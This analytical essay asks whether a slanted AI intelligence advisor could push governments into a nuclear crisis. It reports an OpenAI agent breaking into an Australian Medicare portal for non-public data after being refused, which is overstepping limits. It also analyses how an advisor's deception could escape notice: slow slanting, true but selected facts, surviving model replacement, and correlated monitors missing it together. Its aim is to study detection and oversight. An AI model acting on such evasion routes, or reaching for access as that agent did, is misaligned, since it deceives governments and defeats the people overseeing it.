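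A nuclear crisis is far easier to cause than extinction. RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the aim of doing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. To manufacture a crisis, an advisor would need only to mislead people without being caught. It would not have to convince them that a nuclear strike was necessary, as the soft disinformation in RAND's study does, because people need much less convincing to take a precaution. RAND's conclusion about extinction is therefore no reason to think that an advisor could not manufacture a crisis. It is not evidence that one could, either, because the study did not estimate how often such a deception would work.

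### Weeks or years

AI Frontiers identifies arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as three ways AI may already be making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. Arms races take years, while machines can shorten a decision to minutes. The time taken in the earlier cases varies almost as widely.

| Case | How it began | First major response | Later escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Reports of German troops, about 19 May | Partial mobilisation, 1 day later | Hitler's new invasion directive, 11 days after the reports |
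| Egypt and Israel, 1967 | Soviet warning, 13 May | Egyptian troops enter Sinai, 1 day later | Israeli nuclear preparations and then war, within 23 days |
| Kargil, 1999 | India hears of intruders, 3 May | Indian air strikes, 23 days later | Pakistani nuclear threat, 28 days after the first report |
| VRYAN | Computer model running by the end of the 1970s | RYaN begins, May 1981 | Soviet air force alert, November 1983, about four years after the model |

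In 1938 and 1967, governments moved troops within about a day of a false report, which left little time to check it carefully. But both governments already knew of the danger. Czechoslovakia had watched Germany annex Austria two months earlier, and Egypt had a defence pact with Syria, which Israel was publicly threatening. A calm government would have fewer plans ready and less reason to hurry. The Kargil crisis escalated quickly despite good relations between the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, but the intruders there were real.

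VRYAN, which the KGB developed during détente, is the only case in the table that involves a computer. It is also the case where the effect of the advice is least certain, because so much else went wrong between the superpowers in those years.

A slow route appeals to people who think advice can create a crisis from calm because it changes what leaders expect before any alarming report arrives. If two years of slanted assessments persuaded leaders that the chance of an attack in an ordinary week was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, a single alarming report would raise their estimate to 1 percent, and three would raise it to even odds.

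A longer period also raises the chance of a real incident that the advice could make look hostile, such as a collision at sea or an unusual exercise. If such incidents happen at random, once a year on average, the chance of at least one is 86 percent over two years but 6 percent over 23 days.

Slow persuasion has its own weakness, because people forget. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If influence kept shrinking at that rate, the combined effect of one such conversation a month would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. The real limit is probably higher, since fading seems to slow down. In the later experiment, about 15 percent of the effect remained after five to ten months. Even so, a small slant would not automatically grow into a large one.

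A slow route to a nuclear alert would depend less on how much suspicion built up than on whether it led to spending and deployments, because actions last longer than opinions. A government that buys missiles because of slanted assessments will still have the missiles after its officials have forgotten the assessments, and its rival will still be able to count them.

Current AI systems probably could not carry out a deliberate deception over several years. AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight before it could threaten human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. Manufacturing a crisis would be easier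 than taking control of humanity, and a steady slant in an advisor's output would not require a plan. VRYAN's assumption that a stronger America might attack lasted for years because nobody removed it from the program. Planning would matter more if the advisor had to hold back until a suitable incident occurred and keep its story consistent.

### New officials and new models

Many of the people who read an advisor's assessments will leave their jobs over several years. American military officers typically change posts every two or three years. If a third of an agency's readers left each year, 44 percent of the original group would remain after two years and 13 percent after five. New readers would not have absorbed the slant of earlier assessments, and some would bring different views of the rival.

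New officials would also have less to compare the assessments with. An official who has followed China for ten years may notice that the descriptions have become more alarming for no obvious reason, while a recent arrival may take them as normal. High turnover could therefore make readers less suspicious and a gradual change harder to see.

A change of leader can matter more than a change of staff. The Soviet Union had four leaders between November 1982 and March 1985, and RYaN continued under the last of them without another war scare. But Vladimir Putin has dominated Russian politics since 2000, and Xi Jinping has led China since 2012. If such a leader becomes suspicious, the suspicion may last for decades, even as the staff changes.

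AI models are replaced faster than most officials. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company withdraws its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a similar schedule for the versions businesses and developers use. The times in the table are approximate and run from the dates in the models' names.

| Model | Date in its name | End of service | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
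| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |

A model may disappear from a consumer product much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after its release, although developers could still use it (OpenAI, 2026). The newest models in Anthropic's list, from November 2026, will stay in service until at least November 2027.

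Model replacement obstructs a slow route much more than a fast one. If a model lasts 14 months, an advisor that has to keep its slant for two years will be replaced at least once, and more often twice. If each new model had an even chance of sharing its predecessor's slant, the slant would have a 25 percent chance of surviving two replacements. A deception lasting 23 days, as long as the 1967 crisis took to reach war, would meet a replacement only about 5 percent of the time.

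These figures overstate the protection, because government systems may keep a model longer than the companies' public schedules imply. Anthropic's dates do not apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Google-managed version of its service, which set their own. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. No company can withdraw an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, from an agency that already has a copy.

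Successive models from one company are also likely to have similar training, so a slant that came from the training might reappear. The old model's assessments would stay in the agency's files, so a new model asked to summarise two years of reporting on a rival would read them and might repeat their slant even if it had none of its own.

Replacing a model does, however, let an agency compare the old and new models on the same material. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for a generally available one. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models before switching, and to compare their answers, speed and cost. If an agency did this with raw reports about a rival, rather than finished assessments from its files, it might find that one model consistently described the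 rival as more hostile than the other did, though it would still have to work out which model was wrong.

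## Who would notice, and whether it would stop the crisis

An agency might find a slant in the advice by chance when it compares an old model with a new one during a routine upgrade. Many other people have their own information about the rival, so they could notice that the government's picture of it was wrong without knowing anything about the AI. In calm conditions the government has time to ask them. But to stop the crisis, the correction has to come before the government moves its forces, or the leaders who moved them must be willing to withdraw them.

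### Who could contradict the advisor

An independent channel is a source of information whose errors do not depend on the AI advisor. A government that follows a rival closely might have eight. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Channel | What it could catch | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Other intelligence agencies | Claims that their own sources do not support | Hours to weeks |
| Satellites and intercepted messages | Forces that are not where the advisor puts them, orders that nobody gave | Hours to days |
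| Allies | The same, from separate sources | Days |
| Embassies | Ordinary life in a capital that is supposedly preparing for war | Days |
| Commercial imagery and open-source analysts | Large troop movements that are not taking place | About a day |
| The press | False claims that become public | Minutes to months |
| The rival's own statements | Any false accusation the rival hears about | Hours |
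| The AI developer's monitoring | Unintended behaviour by the model | Days to months |

Most of these are better at checking a rival's capabilities than its intentions. In late May 1967 American intelligence agencies correctly estimated that Israel would control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first. They had done worse on intentions. After the air battle of 7 April they concluded that neither side would soon seek another big fight. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, conceded in *Draft Briefing by Director of Central Intelligence Helms* that this conclusion had not allowed for Nasser's reaction to the next Israeli warning.

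Satellite intelligence was slow in 1967. The CIA had two satellites in orbit in the second half of May, and each could make only six or eight passes over the Middle East. A photograph from 29 May showed no sign of the 5,000 Egyptian soldiers who were supposed to be holding Sharm el-Sheikh, which commands the Straits of Tiran. Egypt had announced the closure of the straits six days earlier, and Israel was already responding to the announcement.

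Commercial satellites can now photograph most places about once a day in clear weather, and analysts outside government can publish what they find. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, anyone could see pictures of Russian forces near the border while Moscow denied planning to attack. The pictures showed where the forces were, but several European governments still doubted that Russia would invade. Within days, such pictures would probably expose an advisor that invented an army, but they might not expose one that was wrong only about an army's purpose. Intercepted conversations come closer to revealing purpose, as India's recordings of General Musharraf did in 1999, although Indian troops had already found the intruders by then.

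Allies and embassies can send people to look. Over one weekend in May 1938, British attachés drove through the German border districts and found no troop concentrations. Britain warned Germany not to attack that same weekend, so a friendly government can spread an alarm while still investigating it. An embassy can't help if it refuses to look. In 1967 the Soviet ambassador turned down Israel's invitation to inspect the Syrian border, and Prime Minister Eshkol complained in a letter to the Soviet premier on 1 June that Soviet officials and newspapers had kept repeating the accusation.

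The same accusation had failed some months before. According to JTA's *U.N. Teams Disprove Charges of Israel Massing Troops Against Syria*, seven teams of United Nations observers searched the Israeli side of the border from dawn to dusk, apparently in October 1966, and reported the next day that they had found no evidence of a mobilisation. The Security Council had asked for the inspection. Egypt did not send its army into Sinai. The inspection is the clearest success among these cases, and it came before anyone had taken a precaution that would have been awkward to reverse.

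The press reports public events quickly. When war broke out on 5 June 1967, American monitors heard about it on Israeli radio 20 minutes before the news agencies had it and 50 minutes before the first official report. But reporters cannot correct a secret assessment they have not seen. The public learned that a chatbot had misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo only after officials had stopped the boarding.

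A rival can deny a false accusation almost at once. Eshkol (1967), in *Six-Day War*, a statement to the Israeli parliament, said that before Egyptian forces crossed the Suez Canal, Israel had told the UN that the reports were baseless. But a denial is weak evidence, because a government planning an attack would deny it too. Israel's denial worked against the invented nuclear threat to Pakistan in 2016, but that story came only from an obscure website. The Egyptian commander, Field Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer (1967), by contrast, told his forces in *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai* that the information came from "reliable reports". An offer to let the other side inspect is stronger evidence than a denial, because a government planning an attack would hesitate to make it.

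Leaders can also ask each other directly. Hotline messages between Washington and Moscow in June 1967 arrived within one to three minutes, according to the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

### What a developer might see, and when it might tell

The developer, unusually, could discover that something is wrong with the advisor without knowing anything about the rival, such as whether a Chinese division has left its barracks, which it has no way to check. It can review samples of the model's work for behaviour it did not intend, though it may see little of what the model writes on a classified network.

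An Australian case shows how long a developer's discovery can take to reach a government. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

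| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the responsible agency, Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
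| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took another four weeks to tell the Australians, and wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

Noticing took at most 54 of the 92 days. Passing the news along, first inside the company and then inside the government, took the rest. The Kargil crisis lasted 84 days from the shepherds' report to the end of the fighting, so it would have ended before a warning this slow reached the prime minister's office.

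The OpenAI case shows that a developer can know about serious misbehaviour for weeks before the affected government does. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Its email reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and a company that found its model inventing war preparations would presumably warn someone sooner. An agent in a training run also differs from an advisor inside a defence ministry.

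### How long a deception could stay hidden

If there is a 10 percent chance each month that somebody discovers a misleading campaign, the chance that it is still hidden after n months is 0.9ⁿ.

| Length of campaign | Chance that nobody has discovered it |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% |
| 12 months | 28% |
| 24 months | 8% |

Discovery is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a slow campaign than to a fast one. A campaign as short as the 1967 crisis, which took 23 days to reach war, would stay hidden 92 percent of the time.

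A slow campaign might also depend on a real incident, such as a collision at sea, that the advisor could present as hostile. The longer the campaign waits, the more likely both an incident and discovery become. If such incidents happen once a year on average, and discovery has the same 10 percent monthly chance, the incident comes first about 44 percent of the time, which makes discovery slightly more likely to come first.

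Assuming a steady 10 percent chance of discovery each month makes detection look too likely, because it treats every agency as equally watchful. If half of all agencies checked carefully, with a 20 percent monthly chance of discovery, and the other half never checked, the average would still start at 10 percent. But after two years, a campaign in a randomly chosen agency would have about a 50 percent chance of still being hidden, compared with 8 percent before, because nearly all the surviving campaigns would be in agencies that never check. Such neglect is more likely in peacetime, when routine briefings give staff little reason to check. But advice that grows more alarming should attract more attention, raising the chance of discovery just as the advice becomes dangerous.

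### Whether four checks are really four

If four independent channels each miss a deception half the time, all four will miss it about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). If all four rely on the same model, they may well miss it together, and that figure can approach 50 percent.

Several channels could come to depend on one model without anybody planning it. Imagery analysts might use it to label photographs, diplomats to summarise local newspapers and an ally to translate intercepts. Some of this would improve the checks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could help operators tell real missile launches from false alarms and recognise malfunctioning equipment. Agahi also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. A system that merges sources could find connections that people miss, but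 its mistakes could look like findings supported separately by satellites, radars and spies.

An obvious precaution is to use models from different companies. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this helps less than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so the remaining mistakes may become more alike as models improve.

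Adding more models does not solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three overestimated the chance that the event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If the question were whether a rival would attack, the same bias would produce false warnings from all three.

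The correlation probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro measured errors against what happened, so whenever something unlikely occurred, every sensible forecaster erred in the same direction. Spiro's comparison figure for humans, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from other research, and the models are old. More encouragingly, Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models. Spiro also found no clear sign that the models' bias had spread to these forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, although the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Experienced people who form their own view may still be an independent channel.

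Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why switching to a different family of models achieves so little. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with independent errors would accept some of the same false claims by coincidence, and correlated errors add to that overlap. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, independent errors would let 4 percent past both. With a correlation of 0.36 the figure is 9.8 percent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 percent. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it much further, to 4.2 percent.

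Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations in tests of 15 models. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 8.9 and 9.8 percent, and with another method it was slightly higher across families. Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This catches contradictions, but not a consistent mistake that two models share.

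The next table applies these correlations to the four channels that each miss half the time. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the four either share a single verdict or judge independently. The correlations come from quite different tasks.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that all four channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6% |
| 0.26 (different model families) | 18% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 22% |
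| 0.77 (the three forecasting models) | 40% |
| 1 (one model throughout) | 50% |

All of these experiments measured ordinary errors, not misalignment. A misaligned slant that came from one company's training might be missing from another company's model. If so, a second model would be a better check on misalignment than on ordinary errors. Nobody seems to have measured this for assessments of a rival state, but a channel that uses no language model avoids the uncertainty.

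### One developer's model in both capitals

Two rivals could also buy their advisors from the same company. Nobody has studied this, and the nearest evidence comes from two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues analysed. Models from the same company were associated with only about 2 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers on one leaderboard and about 7 on the other, so rivals with different suppliers might share many errors as well.

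A factual error would probably do less harm if it reached both governments than if it reached only one. Suppose a model's output wrongly showed both India and Pakistan that Indian tanks were moving toward the border. Indian leaders would know where their tanks were, and would have reason to distrust the model's next claim about Pakistan.

A shared assumption would be harder to catch. If the model tended to mistake precautions for preparations to attack, it would misread India's precautions when advising Islamabad and Pakistan's when advising New Delhi. Neither government could correct this from knowledge of its own forces, because the error would always concern the other side's intentions. If each government has a 20 percent chance of misreading a harmless precaution and they err independently, both will misread each other 4 percent of the time. If both accept the same model's interpretation,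 that could rise to as much as 20 percent.

This is an upper limit, because the same model may advise its two customers differently. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, recommendations varied a good deal depending on which country the model was advising.

One advantage of a shared supplier would be that finding a fault once could protect both governments. But the company would have to tell them both, and its own government might not want a rival to hear about it.

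### Advice with nothing false in it

Most of the channels work by showing that a claim is untrue, so there would be nothing to refute if the advisor only chose which true facts to emphasise. Every exercise it mentioned would have taken place, and every hostile speech would be in the newspapers. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this objection. Their models persuaded people mainly by giving them large amounts of information, and invented claims added little.

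The Soviet warning to Egypt in 1967 may be a precedent. In *The June War*, Parker (1992), who had been political counsellor at the American embassy in Cairo, reviews several theories about the warning. One, from the historian Nadav Safran, is that Moscow had obtained a genuine Israeli plan for a large operation against Syria and passed it on without revealing that it was only a contingency plan, of the kind armies often write and never use. If Safran was right, an authentic document misled Egypt because of what the Soviets left out. Parker treats such explanations with caution.

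However, weak distortion also moves leaders less. In the earlier calculations, three reports were enough to justify moving some units in a quiet week, because each was ten times as likely if an attack was coming as if it was not. If a selected but true fact were only one and a half times as likely, leaders would need 16 such facts to justify the same move, and 29 to think an attack more likely than not. This assumes that they treat each fact as separate evidence, which they should not do if one advisor chose them all.

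An advisor that writes every day could supply 29 facts in a few weeks, so the reply is not decisive. But readers also see facts that the advisor did not choose, and a slant leaves a pattern even if each sentence is true. For example, an even-handed summary might draw half its items from alarming news, and a slanted one 60 percent. Among 100 items, an even-handed advisor would include at least 60 alarming ones by chance about 3 percent of the time, so nobody could be sure that the advisor was slanted. Among 400 items, it would include at least 240 less than once in 20,000 times.

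Somebody would have to do the counting and know what an even-handed summary looks like. The second is harder, because a rival that really is becoming more hostile also produces more alarming news. Comparing the summaries with the raw reports would help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for periodic independent reviews of nuclear systems that take AI into account, including the AI that supports intelligence analysis. Such a review could look for a slant across months of summaries, which an official reading one summary cannot do.

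The reply therefore seems stronger against a sudden crisis than against a slow one. An advisor that reported true but selected facts could rarely frighten a calm government in a week. It might do so over a year or two, and preventing that would depend on whether anyone checked what the advice left out.

### Noticing, tracing and reversing

Somebody may notice that a claim is false without finding out where it came from. Even if they trace its source, they may not be able to undo what governments have done because of it.

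| Case | Noticing the error | Tracing it | Reversing the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Within days | Historians still disagree | No |
| Egypt and Israel, 1967 | Within days | To Moscow, though its motives remain disputed | No |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Within 54 days | To an OpenAI agent | Partly: staff worked to secure the portal, but the agent had already retrieved data |
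| Chinese ship, 2026 | Just before the boarding | To a chatbot | Yes, because the operation had not begun |

In 1938 the British attachés found out where the German divisions were, but this could not ease Hitler's anger at appearing to have backed down. He issued the new invasion directive a week after the alarm ended.

The 1967 case is even clearer because the same document refuted the false report and described the continuing danger. The United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967) refuted the Soviet warning on 19 May, six days after it was given. In the same report, U Thant called the situation more menacing "than at any time since the fall of 1956", when Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt. Egypt had meanwhile moved its army and demanded that the UN force leave, so the Egyptian and Israeli armies now faced each other directly for the first time in over ten years.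 Thant repeated his warning in a second UN report soon afterwards.

On the same day, Israel's chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, told his generals that "we are finished with the issue of intentions" and that they would now prepare for what Egypt was able to do, according to Siman-Tov and Even. That was a reasonable response to an army on the border, but it meant that evidence about how the misunderstanding began no longer affected Israeli planning.

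Nasser did not drop the claim either. On 23 May, while announcing the closure of the straits, he again accused Israel of "huge" troop concentrations, according to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation. In a note delivered that day, the United States told Egypt and its neighbours that it had no reason to think any of them was planning aggression. Israeli leaders really had made public threats against Syria, however, and no inspection of the border could refute those.

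Parker would object that the false report mattered less than this suggests. He argues that Egypt's leaders knowingly chose confrontation because they overestimated their own army. Nasser closed the straits believing that war was at least as likely as not. If Parker is right, refuting the report failed to stop the crisis because it removed a pretext but not the motive. The case would then be weaker evidence that a false report can create a crisis, but still a reason not to rely on corrections, since leaders who have found other reasons for a policy do not need the original one.

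Tracing a false claim to its source matters even when it comes too late to prevent the first precaution. Officials who know a claim was false but blame a careless analyst may go on trusting the advisor that supplied it, and they would then have to catch its next false claim separately. In 1938 the Czechoslovak government could at least question its agents. An agency today would need a record of which parts of an assessment came from an AI. Without one, it might not think to ask whether the AI was the source.

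How easily a government can reverse course depends largely on what it has done. It can stop extra reconnaissance flights without explaining itself to anyone. The American bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 shut them down again. A public mobilisation is harder to reverse because the rival has reacted, allies have made promises and the leader's reputation is at stake. A correction is therefore most useful before the government takes the first precaution that the rival is likely to respond to, and in calm conditions there should be more time to make it.

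After that point, tracing the error to a machine could still help in a way that was impossible in 1938. If both governments accepted that an AI advisor had misled one of them, that government's leaders could withdraw their forces without seeming to give in to a threat. But the rival might suspect an excuse, and the evidence would probably be in classified assessments that governments dislike showing to adversaries. Disclosure can be uncomfortable even when it involves a friendly company and health statistics. The documents that Information Age describes show Australian officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.
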